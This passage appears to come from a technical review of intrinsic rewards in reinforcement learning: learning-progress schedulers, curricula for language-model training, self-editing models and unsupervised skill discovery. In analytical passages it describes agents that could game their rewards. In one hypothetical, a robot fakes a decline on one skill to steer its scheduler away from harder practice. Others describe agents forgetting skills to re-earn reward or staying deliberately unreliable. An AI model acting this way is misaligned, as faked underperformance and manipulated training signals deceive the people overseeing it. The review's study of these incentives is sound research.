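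Chance alone can produce some of this reward. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each test has ten attempts, two successive scores will differ by about 0.1 on average, even though the agent's skill is constant. Ten such differences add up to about 1.0 of absolute progress, as much as mastering a new skill from scratch.

None of this happened to the robots in the earlier experiments, which did not plan how to increase their progress. But forgetting and relearning are common in training even when nothing rewards them. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked how often language models solved individual problems during reinforcement learning on a fixed set. In this kind of training, a model answers each problem several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse answers. It learns nothing more from a problem it always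 solves, and it can gradually lose the ability to solve that problem while it learns from others.

Shen and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's success rate on each problem. The total can exceed 1 only if the success rate fell at some point. They also measure how far the success rate on each problem rose to its peak and how far it had fallen from that peak by the end. In one run on competition mathematics, a model with about eight billion parameters improved from 23.7% to 34.4%. This rise of 10.7 points combined gains of 28.2 points with later losses of 17.5. When the researchers mixed the model's earlier correct solutions back into its training, it gained less (22.1 points) but lost only 4.5, and finished at 41.3%.

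Signed progress would rank these runs correctly, at 10.7 and 17.6 points. Absolute progress would come to at least 45.7 points in the first run and at least 26.6 in the second, so it would probably favour the run that forgot more and ended up worse. A reward for personal bests, which counts only the gain up to the best score on each problem, would also favour the worse run because it ignores losses. It prevents a learner from earning more reward by forgetting and relearning, but gives the learner no reason to keep what it has learned.

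### Comparisons on a robot arm and in a survival game

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, compared many such signals on the same task. A simulated arm with two joints had eight objects around it. Two were easy to learn to reach (fewer than 2,000 attempts), two were hard (more than 20,000), and four were out of reach. Each object had its own small neural network, which learned from a reward of 1 for touching it. A separate selector chose which network would practise next, and each signal was tested as the selector's reward.

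Some of these signals came from a predictor of what the arm would sense next, and others from a predictor of whether it would reach its object. For each kind of predictor, the researchers tried both the size of the error and the recent fall in that error. They ran every version 180 times, with 400,000 attempts per run, and counted how many attempts the arm needed to average 95% success on the four reachable objects.

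The best signal measured how unexpected each success was. Before each attempt, a predictor given only the target object estimated the probability of success, P. The selector received 1 − P if the arm succeeded and 0 if it failed. Once P matches the true success rate C, the average reward is C(1 − C), which is 0 for an impossible goal, 0.25 for one the arm reaches half the time, and 0 for a mastered one. With this signal, the arm reached the 95% mark after about 130,000 attempts on average. It was the only signal based on prediction error that reached 95% in every run. Choosing objects at random reached 93% by the end, and rewarding errors in predicting the arm's next sensations reached 91%.

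Rewarding the fall in error was slower with the best predictor, needing about 150,000 attempts even at its best setting, and was more sensitive to how fast the predictor learned. Santucci and colleagues attribute this to a weaker and noisier signal. But it improved results with some of the poorer predictors. One of these had kept sending the arm back to an easy object long after the arm had mastered it, because the prediction error never disappeared. That error had stopped shrinking, so rewarding only its fall let the arm move on to other objects.

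The experiment included no goal that depended on luck, which favoured surprise over progress. On a goal that the arm could reach only half the time however much it practised, the reward for surprise at success would remain 0.25 per attempt, while the reward for progress would average zero. The researchers also did not try plain success as the selector's reward, so the experiment compares two rewards that both fade with mastery.

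Pappalardo and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes equipment and fights creatures. When all the goals mattered equally, choosing them by absolute progress beat both choosing at random and choosing those with a middling success rate. This held for an agent limited to the game's basic actions and for one that could also use behaviour it had learned for other goals. Choosing by progress did much worse when only one goal mattered. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent reached the dungeon 2% of the time and never collected 64 pieces of wood or placed a furnace. The method gave no weight to progress on any other goal, and progress on the target stayed at zero until the first success.

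Before training began, the team then asked a language model which goals would help with which others and when each would be ready to practise. With this advice, the same agent succeeded 44% of the time at the dungeon, 17% at the wood and 79% at the furnace. When all goals counted equally, the advice helped the agent limited to basic actions learn a little faster at first. The agent that could reuse its behaviour gained more, and its average success rose from 25.5% to 31.3%. Learning progress showed which goals the agent could learn now, but it was a poor guide to which goals would help it learn others later.

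### Stopping, repeating and looking for more

If the list of goals is fixed and progress is measured accurately, rewarding signed progress stops driving the agent to improve once it has mastered every goal. After that, the agent has reason to practise an old skill only when the skill would otherwise decline, because any decline reduces its reward.

An agent rewarded for success on its current goal keeps exercising old skills and has no reason to leave the one it performs most reliably. Rewarding absolute or positive-only progress can also keep an agent on old skills, but the agent must lose each skill, or pretend to, before it can get reward from it again.

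Rewarding signed progress drives an agent to look for new skills if it can add goals to its list. It earns 1.0 for each new goal it masters from nothing, and goals it has already mastered earn nothing more. A reward for standing competence has the same effect on an agent that plans ahead. Neither reward depends on how useful a goal is, so the agent also has reason to choose goals that are quick to master. If every point on a table counts as a separate goal, a robot arm can earn 1.0 for learning to touch one point and another 1.0 for the point a millimetre to its left.

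## Who receives the reward: the task scheduler or the agent

Suppose a robot is learning to catch a ball and to throw one at a target. Its engineers want to use learning progress to decide how it spends its time. They can add a scheduler that picks the skill for each day's practice, and reward the scheduler when the robot gets better. Or they can let the robot decide what to do all day, and reward the robot itself for getting better.

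A day of throwing raises the robot's hit rate from 0.2 to 0.5. If there is a scheduler, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each hit and 0 for each miss, and training adjusts its neural network to make the movements that led to hits more likely. The scheduler receives the 0.3 increase as its reward. Its only parameters are two numbers, one per skill, and the reward raises the number for throwing. The increase does not change the robot's network, and the reward for a miss is 0 no matter how much the robot learned from it.

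If the robot earns the 0.3 reward instead, training reinforces whatever it did before its hit rate rose, such as fetching the ball, trying a new grip or watching a better thrower. The network that moves the arm also learns these habits and keeps them when training ends. If engineers had used a scheduler instead, they could delete it at that point without changing the robot's behavior.

Most of the robots described earlier have schedulers, although their designers describe them as choosing their own goals. In CURIOUS, for example, progress affects only which skill the robot practises. The reward for progress is still intrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) note in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that whether a motivation is intrinsic depends on why an agent acts, not on where the reward is located.

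### Schedulers that earn reward for progress

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, built a scheduler from a bandit algorithm, a method for finding out which of several slot machines pays best. Each task is a machine, and the payout is the network's progress. The scheduler keeps a weight wₖ for each of N tasks and picks task k with probability

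π(k) = (1 − ε) · exp(wₖ) / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ) + ε/N

where ε, set at 0.05, is the share of choices left to chance. After each choice, the network trains on a batch of examples from the task. The scheduler measures what the network gained, divides the gain by the time the batch took, and adjusts the task's weight. The simplest measure is the fall in the network's error on the batch it has just studied. The network trains only to reduce its prediction errors, whatever the scheduler earns.

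In one experiment, a network had to read a string of bits and reproduce it a given number of times. The strings had 1 to 13 items and were repeated 1 to 13 times, which made 169 tasks. Networks that trained only on the hardest task never learned it. With the best scheduler, which chose tasks using a measure of how much information the network's weights held, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as with random choice. On 20 question-answering tasks, choosing tasks by the fall in error worked better than random choice, but most other measures matched random choice or did worse. Graves and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because the tasks on which a network is improving fastest already produce the largest changes in its weights.

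In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried a scheduler on a harder problem, Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. The agent had five minutes to obtain a requested item and received a reward of 1 if it succeeded. There were 107 possible items, ranging from dirt to diamond equipment.

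The scheduler kept two running averages of the agent's success rate on each item, one of which responded more slowly to new results. The gap between them measured recent progress. The team wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few, so the scheduler transformed both averages before taking the gap, making a rise from 10% to 20% count about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. It gave about 90% of practice to the roughly 20% of items with the most progress.

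The agent also earned a bonus for collecting items nobody had asked for. In some runs the bonus covered every item, and in others only items that the agent obtained less than 10% of the time when asked.

| How the next item was chosen | Bonus | Items learned, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | All items | 43 |
| At random | Unreliable items only | about 70 |
| By rises in success | Unreliable items only | 79, with repeated collapses |
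| By rises and falls in success | Unreliable items only | 82 |

An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. Each row shows a single run because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but the team reports little variation between runs. The collapses happened when the agent improved at finding a surface item, such as saplings. The scheduler then sent it to the surface more often, and it got better at finding other surface items but forgot how to mine.

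The scheduler added 12 items to the 70 that the agent learned with the bonus alone. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not try the scheduler without the bonus, so its effect on its own is unknown. The agent receives the bonus and can see which items currently carry one, so its network can learn to pursue items it is bad at collecting. This is close to a reward for improvement, but the agent earns the bonus by collecting the item, whether or not it is getting better at doing so, and loses the bonus once it collects the item reliably. An agent that could plan across its whole training might therefore earn the most by staying slightly unreliable.

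### Rewarding a gap in ability

A curriculum can also emerge when nobody earns reward for progress. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained three networks together in a system called PAIRED. One, the adversary, builds mazes. The other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible score:

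regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If the adversary walls off the exit, the protagonist and the antagonist both score 0 and the adversary earns nothing. It also earns nothing if both solve the maze equally well. To earn a reward, it has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Because faster solutions score higher, it earns most from the easiest maze of this kind. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

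The antagonist also receives the regret as its reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of the regret. The protagonist can raise its reward by solving the current maze, but it does not choose the next one. When the protagonist improves, the adversary's reward falls.

Dennis and colleagues then tested protagonists on mazes designed by people. Those trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a larger maze in 18%. Those trained against an adversary rewarded only for lowering their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, respectively. Protagonists trained on random layouts solved neither.

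Calculating true regret requires the best possible score, so many later methods use rough estimates computed from the agent's own play. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 layouts of a simulated robot-navigation task. One did not correlate with whether the robot could solve a layout only some of the time, and it rose slightly with the robot's success rate. The other had a weak and very noisy correlation. Schedulers using these estimates were sending agents back to layouts they had already mastered.

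Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with a score they call learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a layout. The factor p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. In the comparison of reward signals, the robot arm that did best was rewarded for unexpected success, and its average reward was also p(1 − p). Sampling layouts by learnability outperformed the earlier methods in four test environments.

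### Picking questions for a language model

Language models now learn mathematics and other reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning on large sets of questions. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use learnability to choose the questions. To tell better answers from worse ones, training compares each answer with the model's average on the same question:

advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the question

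Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, and each correct one earns 1 and each wrong one 0. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0, so the model has spent computing time on a question that doesn't change its weights. With four correct answers, the advantages are +0.5 for the correct ones and −0.5 for the wrong ones. With one correct answer, they are +0.875 for that answer and −0.125 for each of the others. The average squared advantage is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that are correct, so it is 0.25 when four of the eight are correct and about 0.11 when one is.

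LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and keeps the quarter with the highest learnability. It trains the model on those, then discards all the scores and draws new questions. Its scheduler therefore doesn't learn and receives no reward. LILO uses learnability only to sort questions and rewards the model only for correct answers.

Foster and colleagues tested LILO on two small models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points in all five comparisons, including a rise from 19.1% to 21.8% on competition mathematics. The models reached the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Training time can fall by less than this, because the extra answers make each step longer. They lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds with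 one algorithm, but added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step with another that already generated many answers per question.

Foster and colleagues write in the conference abstract that they prove LILO maximises expected improvement, but their theorem only gives an upper limit on improvement. Under some simplifying assumptions, a training step on a question improves the model by at most an amount proportional to the question's learnability, p(1 − p). Low learnability therefore limits improvement, but high learnability doesn't guarantee it. If the answer depends on a coin toss, for example, the score stays at 0.25 forever, as it does with the reward for unexpected success. The Minecraft team chose learning progress instead of success rates for this reason, since their agent could collect jungle wood only when it happened to start near a jungle.

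LILO did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy on simpler school problems, where the models came to solve nearly 95% of their training questions but fewer than 60% of the test questions. It also barely improved a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, although many questions still had high learnability for that model.

Other developers adopted similar filters in 2025. As Foster and colleagues recount, DAPO, an open training system, drops questions that a model always solves or never solves. Meta did much the same for Llama 4, using a curriculum of rising difficulty, and the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 was trained more often on the questions it failed more often.

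### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) reward the model itself for learning well. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. In their main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, then answers questions without seeing the passage, and the copy's accuracy determines the original model's reward.

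In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The team trained three copies on each list, 750 copies in all, and kept the best list for each passage. They then trained the original model to produce lists like those 50. All the copies started from the same model, so the list that led to the highest accuracy also produced the greatest improvement.

The copies absorb the facts in the passages, and the team discards these copies after the test. The reward changes the original model's weights, reinforcing a way of writing notes. A second round starts from this model, which now writes better notes.

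After two rounds of reinforcement learning, a model with seven billion parameters correctly answered 47.0% of questions about new passages using its own notes. It scored 32.7% with no training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% with notes it wrote before any reinforcement learning. With notes by GPT-4.1, a far larger model, it scored 46.3%. When the model studied 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8% with its own notes and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's.

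The reward probably taught the model, in part, to write more. The untrained model scored 49.3% when asked for a long list of implications and 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways, both higher than the trained model's score with the original instruction. But reinforcement learning also helped with these instructions, raising the score with the rewriting instruction to 55.6%.

In another experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how fast to learn. After reinforcement learning, its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 before. The attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

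When Zweiger and colleagues had a SEAL model study passages one after another and keep each update, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. The reward for a self-edit depends only on questions about the current passage, so it doesn't penalise notes that damage older knowledge. They suggest adding a penalty for this, which would bring the reward closer to progress summed over everything the model knows. Calculating the reward is also slow, at 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, and someone has to supply the questions.

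*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, defines a self-edit more broadly as any executable procedure a system uses to try to make its future version better at a task. Such a procedure could rewrite the software around the model, but both studies limit self-edits to training data and training settings. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. SEAL does get better at one part of producing them, writing the training data, but people still choose the training method and decide when training happens.

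### Whether only the agent's own reward can teach it to seek improvement

It is roughly true that the Minecraft agent could learn to seek improvement only if it earned reward for improving, though this may not hold for every agent. Its discount factor was 0.999, so a reward a little over three minutes away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. The scheduler averaged the agent's progress over more than 20 million moves. If practice made the agent better the next day, that benefit came far too late to reinforce the decision to practise.

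The conclusion fails when the task itself leaves time to learn. An agent rewarded for its total score over 100 attempts at an unfamiliar game can do better by using the first ten to experiment. Training would then reinforce experimenting, although only the score is rewarded. The agent would be seeking improvement as a means to a higher score, much like Omohundro's chess robot.

Selection among agents can have a similar effect even when each agent's reward is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a simple program two random numbers to predict, both zero on average, so the best guess for each is 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step, so a worse guess now means smaller errors later. Under ordinary training, the program did not exploit this. The researchers then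 trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The copies often learned to make the worse guess, although the measure of error had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues studied programs that alter their future data rather than programs that practise, but a developer who trains many agents under a scheduler and keeps the most capable ones applies the same kind of selection. This could favour agents whose habits happen to make them learn faster, even if no agent was ever rewarded for learning.

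An agent that can influence its scheduler may learn to manipulate it into assigning easier tasks. Suppose the throwing robot catches every ball but hits the target only 10% of the time, and its scheduler favours tasks whose success rate is rising or falling. The scheduler will mostly assign throwing, which earns the robot an average of 0.1 per attempt. But if the robot drops every ball on alternate days, the scheduler will keep assigning catching, and the robot will average 0.5 per attempt. A robot that planned over several days would therefore have reason to fake a decline in catching to avoid throwing, the skill it most needs to practise.

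Rewarding the agent also does not guarantee that it will seek improvement. SEAL writes notes whenever it receives a passage and never decides whether to study, so its training can reinforce good studying but not the decision to study. Zweiger and colleagues imagine later models that decide when to update their weights, and such a model could learn to make that choice.

The scheduler and the agent are also harder to separate when one network does both jobs. In SEAL, the same weights write the notes and answer the questions, and in Absolute Zero, the same weights invent problems and solve them. Zweiger and colleagues point out that SEAL could instead use separate networks, a teacher that writes the notes and a student that learns from them. Only the teacher would then earn reward for improvement, as in SOAR, a later system in which a teacher model sets problems for a student. Training a shared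 network to teach might also change how it behaves as a student. An experimenter could test this by letting SEAL's model choose between answering a question immediately for a small reward and studying first for a chance at a larger one, then offering the same choice to a student trained by a separate teacher.

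## Learning skills before any task is given

In unsupervised skill pretraining, an agent learns many different behaviours, called skills, before it has any task or task reward, whereas a scheduler picks from tasks that somebody has already defined. The agent later gets a task and a reward for doing it, and builds on the skills it already has. The intrinsic reward goes to the network that acts, as it did in SEAL.

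### A reward for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, DIAYN. The agent has a fixed number of skill labels, N. At the start of each episode the algorithm draws a label z at random, and the agent's network receives this label as an input until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, examines each state s that the agent visits and estimates which label the agent has. At every step the agent's reward is

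r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label, and p(z) is 1/N, the chance of picking it blindly. If the agent behaved the same way whatever its label, the discriminator could do no better than chance and the reward would be zero. The agent therefore learns to visit different states under different labels, while the discriminator learns to recognise them. A smaller reward for acting randomly pushes the skills further apart, since a skill that wanders has to keep well away from the others to stay recognisable.

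The average reward is an estimate, from below, of the mutual information between skill and state:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill label before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Since H(Z | S) cannot be negative, their difference, the mutual information, cannot exceed H(Z), which is at most log N for N skills. With 16 skills, the limit is ln 16, or about 2.77 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), which equals 4 bits.

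The reward approaches this limit quickly. It is 2.08 when the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 0.5, 2.67 at 0.9 and 2.76 at 0.99. After that, the agent can gain almost no more reward by making its skills faster, longer or more complicated, and doubling the number of labels raises the limit by only 0.69. Unlike a reward for learning progress, DIAYN's reward stays near its maximum for as long as the agent keeps performing the skills it has.

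An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to practise each skill. It practised the most distinctive skills more and more, so the others had no chance to improve. When Eysenbach and colleagues let DIAYN learn these frequencies too, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten, so they kept every skill equally likely to be practised.

"Diversity Is All You Need" tested DIAYN on several simulated bodies. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on its standard task, although the agent had never received the task's reward. Agents trained directly on the task scored 1,000 to 3,000. With other skills, the hopper fell over at once and scored less than 100. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many curves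 but never in a straight line.

The hopper's success depended heavily on the rules of its environment. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested DIAYN on two versions of the hopper. In one, an episode ended when the hopper lost its balance. DIAYN beat a method that rewards prediction errors, but an agent that received 1 point per step beat both. In the other, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and both DIAYN and the constant reward scored close to zero. Ending the episode after a fall had given the agents a reason to stay upright, which is most of what a hopper needs to learn.

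### The benchmark of 2021

Different teams had tested their methods on different tasks with different learning algorithms, which made the results hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) to fix this. It has twelve tasks for three simulated bodies. A two-legged walker must stand, walk, run and flip; a quadruped must stand, walk, run and jump; and a robot arm must reach four different positions. An agent gets up to 2 million steps in one of these bodies without any task reward, then 100,000 steps to learn each task.

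The team compared eight methods from three families. Knowledge-based methods reward an agent for reaching situations that its predictors get wrong or disagree about. Data-based methods reward it for visiting states unlike those it has seen before. Competence-based methods, including DIAYN with 16 skills, reward it for skills that are easy to tell apart. All eight used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their intrinsic reward.

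To solve the benchmark, a pretrained agent had to match one trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of that agent's performance. Competence-based methods did worst overall, and none had the best average score on any task.

More pretraining helped some agents and harmed others. Laskin and colleagues plotted final performance against the length of pretraining for each family of methods, body and type of input, and 9 of the 18 curves stayed flat or fell. The scores below, averaged over the four tasks for each body, show how much the result could vary. APS is a competence-based method, and Disagreement is a knowledge-based one.

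| Method and body | No pretraining | After 100,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, quadruped | 254 | 286 | 673 |
| Disagreement, robot arm | 100 | 145 | 128 |
| APS, robot arm | 100 | 165 | 84 |

Brief pretraining with APS gave the arm a good start, but pretraining for twenty times as long made it perform worse than an arm with no pretraining.

Laskin and colleagues suspected that the competence-based methods had too few skills. Episodes in this benchmark continue after a fall, so an agent with few skills may find it easiest to learn different ways of lying on the ground. They did not test this explanation, but it fits DIAYN's reward. With sixteen skills, that reward can reach 2.77 nats whether the skills are recognisably different poses on the floor or different ways of walking.

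### Paying for variety and distance

CIC, a method proposed by Laskin, Liu and colleagues, specifies a skill with a list of 64 numbers instead of one label out of 16. It also changes the reward, which the agent now earns by moving between states in ways that differ from its earlier moves. A separate network learns which skills go with which moves. On the 2021 benchmark, CIC scored 79% higher than the best earlier competence-based method and 18% higher than the next best method of any kind. Its reward closely resembles that of the data-based methods, but Laskin and colleagues attribute much of its improvement over them to the network that matches skills to moves.

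Later in 2022, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* reported near-optimal scores for agents that learned from camera images. It also noted as a weakness that the benchmark's environment hardly changes between pretraining and the task. An agent can therefore do well by learning how one environment works, and its skills may be of little use in others.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, addressed the problem of skills that differ only slightly. Mutual information measures whether an observer can tell two skills apart, but not how far apart they are. METRA measures that distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. A network φ places each state on a kind of map, on which successive states can be at most 1 unit apart. A skill z is a direction on this map, and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is

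r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

As with learning progress, the rewards telescope, so over an episode from state s₀ to state s_T they add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. If z has length 1, this total cannot exceed the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states. An agent therefore earns little for shifting from one pose on the ground to another and a lot for running a long way. The size of the world and the length of the episode limit the reward, whereas in DIAYN the number of labels did.

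With this reward, a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid learned to move around in varied ways from camera images alone, which no earlier unsupervised method had achieved. But the map leaves out a lot. In two dimensions, it can represent running in every direction but not every position of the legs. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) instead used a distance that gives more weight to changes that are hard to control. Its robot arm learned to move an object in various ways, while earlier methods had mostly found simple, easily learned skills.

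### What pretraining can prepare an agent for

These experiments cannot show whether the skills would suit an untried task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved general results for methods that maximise mutual information. They describe a policy by ρ(s), the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The set of all ρ that an agent can achieve forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. If the reward depends only on the state, at least one corner corresponds to an optimal policy.

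Maximising mutual information puts every skill at a corner of the polytope, so each skill is the best policy for some reward. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the method will normally find at most |S| distinct skills, no matter how many labels it has. The polytope can have as many as |A| to the power |S| corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to about a million corners. An agent that picks the best of its skills without further training will therefore do worse than the best policy on many tasks.

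The skills do better as a starting point. Let ρ be the average over all the skills, which an agent achieves by picking one at random and following it. After pretraining, an adversary chooses the reward, and the agent moves from ρ to a new distribution ρ*. Its total cost is

regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where regret is the agent's shortfall, as in PAIRED, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent had to change. The agent picks the ρ* with the lowest total, and the adversary picks the reward that makes this total as high as possible. The theorem states that the average of the skills is the best starting point against such an adversary, and that the cost in the worst case equals the mutual information.

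This guarantee concerns the worst case, so another starting point may be better for the tasks people actually set. It also assumes an ideal form of learning, in which the agent moves directly from one distribution of states to another without collecting data or working out how to change its network. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model somewhat unrealistic. In practice, agents often start from their single best skill instead of the average the theorem recommends.

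### How many skills a task uses

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned DIAYN on a task by scoring every skill on that task and training the best one further. Agents that started this way learned three standard tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, although the comparison leaves out the pretraining steps. CIC similarly tries out skills for 4,000 steps, or four episodes, then settles on one and trains it for the remaining 96,000.

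A controller can also perform a task by switching among several skills. In one DIAYN experiment, an ant had to visit five points in order, and the controller chose a skill every 100 steps, up to ten times per episode. For a half-cheetah jumping over hurdles, it chose every 10 steps. On both tasks, this worked better than several standard methods that had no such skills.

Skills that one task leaves unused may still be worth having. In a simple navigation test with 25 destinations, the controller needed only one skill for each, yet its average reward rose with the number of skills available. Agents with 50 skills also imitated demonstrations more closely than agents with 5. Since nobody knows the task in advance, having more skills makes it more likely that one will fit.

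Two papers from 2026 suggest that many skills are harder to reuse than these tests imply. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* reports that the meaning of a skill can drift during pretraining, so that old experience no longer matches its label, and that skills can fail in later tasks because the network has come to depend on the wider surroundings. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* reports that skills from a leading distance-maximising method cover the environment reasonably well, but carry over to unfamiliar situations less well than skills learned by copying recorded behaviour. Both papers propose preventing skills from responding to irrelevant information.

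Other researchers have dropped the separate pretraining phase. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses DIAYN or METRA to help a robot explore while it trains on a task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent learns skills as it plays and develops new ones from the experience its choices produce. Learning skills during the task should leave fewer of them unused, but it gives up the original aim of preparing for an unknown task.

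### Falls, hazards and other unwanted skills

*Do's and Don'ts* (2024) reports that skill-discovery methods can teach an agent harmful behaviours, such as tripping, rolling on the ground, or walking into pitfalls and hazardous areas. The intrinsic reward does not discourage these behaviours, since falling into a pit is easy to recognise and may even count as exploration. To prevent this, the paper's method trains a network on fewer than eight videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour, then uses the network's output to adjust the reward. Agents trained this way avoided the unwanted behaviours and learned more complex movements.

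Because a fall can break a real robot, *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which describes skill discovery on physical robots, adds a safety constraint that every skill must satisfy. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) adds human preferences to the reward, and the resulting skills matched those preferences in most of its test environments. Giving the preferences a negative weight led the agent to find skills contrary to human values, so the paper recommends keeping the weight positive.

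These agents learned harmful skills because the reward did not distinguish them from harmless ones, not because the agents had a drive towards danger. More capable agents could do more damage for the same reason. *URLB* warned in 2021 that robots pretrained without a task might inadvertently harm themselves or their surroundings.

### Controllers for whole humanoid bodies

Humanoid robots have many joints and fall over easily, which makes it hard for them to learn skills without a task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that unsupervised exploration of such a body is unlikely to produce much useful experience. The skills learned this way may also have little to do with the tasks people care about. The paper's controller can nevertheless track a movement, reach a goal or maximise a given reward without further training.

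*BFM-Zero* (2025) brought this approach to a real humanoid. An operator can give the robot a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and a single pretrained network carries out the request without retraining. The network learns by unsupervised reinforcement learning, but recordings of human movement keep its behaviour close to what people do. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) relies more heavily on recorded behaviour. It trains a generative model on large behaviour datasets, and its robot can sit down, stand up and do a butterfly kick.

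These controllers come much closer than the hopper did to the original goal of pretraining once for many tasks. They also rely on human data to determine which behaviours are worth learning. This makes them less likely to learn useless behaviours, such as sixteen ways of lying on the floor, but probably also less likely to discover useful movements that no person has ever made.

### More variety without more power

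Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish effective empowerment from potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state, and potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from that state. A hiker on a mountain top has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it. Hikers who set off down different trails use that potential, so their effective empowerment is also high. DIAYN and similar methods reward only effective empowerment.

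Greater variety guarantees some usefulness if there are finitely many states and each state's reward is drawn independently at random, with an average of zero. Ji and colleagues prove that the best skill then earns, on average, at least about half the mutual information (with rewards scaled in a particular way). But this is only a lower limit, and a set of skills with more mutual information can be less useful. For example, two skills that reliably lead to two different places can have higher mutual information than three skills that lead less reliably to three places, even though the three would earn more on average.

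This guarantee fails in a continuous world. A robot arm could learn sixteen skills that stop at almost the same point. With precise enough sensors, a discriminator could still tell them all apart, and the arm would earn the full 2.77 nats. But if the arm then had to get close to a ball, all sixteen skills would score almost the same. Ji and colleagues prove that the number of such skills, and with it the mutual information, can grow without limit while the benefit for any smooth reward stays arbitrarily small.

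Varied skills can still help a group when they do little for an individual. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and compared the results with the behaviour and brain activity of real flies. DIAYN matched the real flies best overall. Its skills differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do. The researchers suggest that such differences help a population cover more ground. The match does not show that flies have a reward like DIAYN's.

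Potential empowerment comes closer to power in the ordinary sense. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid world in which a key gives access to extra areas. An agent rewarded for being in states with high potential empowerment fetched the key, then took it to the middle of the room, where it could reach the most places. An agent trained with DIAYN and only a few labels might never fetch the key, because it could find enough recognisable places without it.

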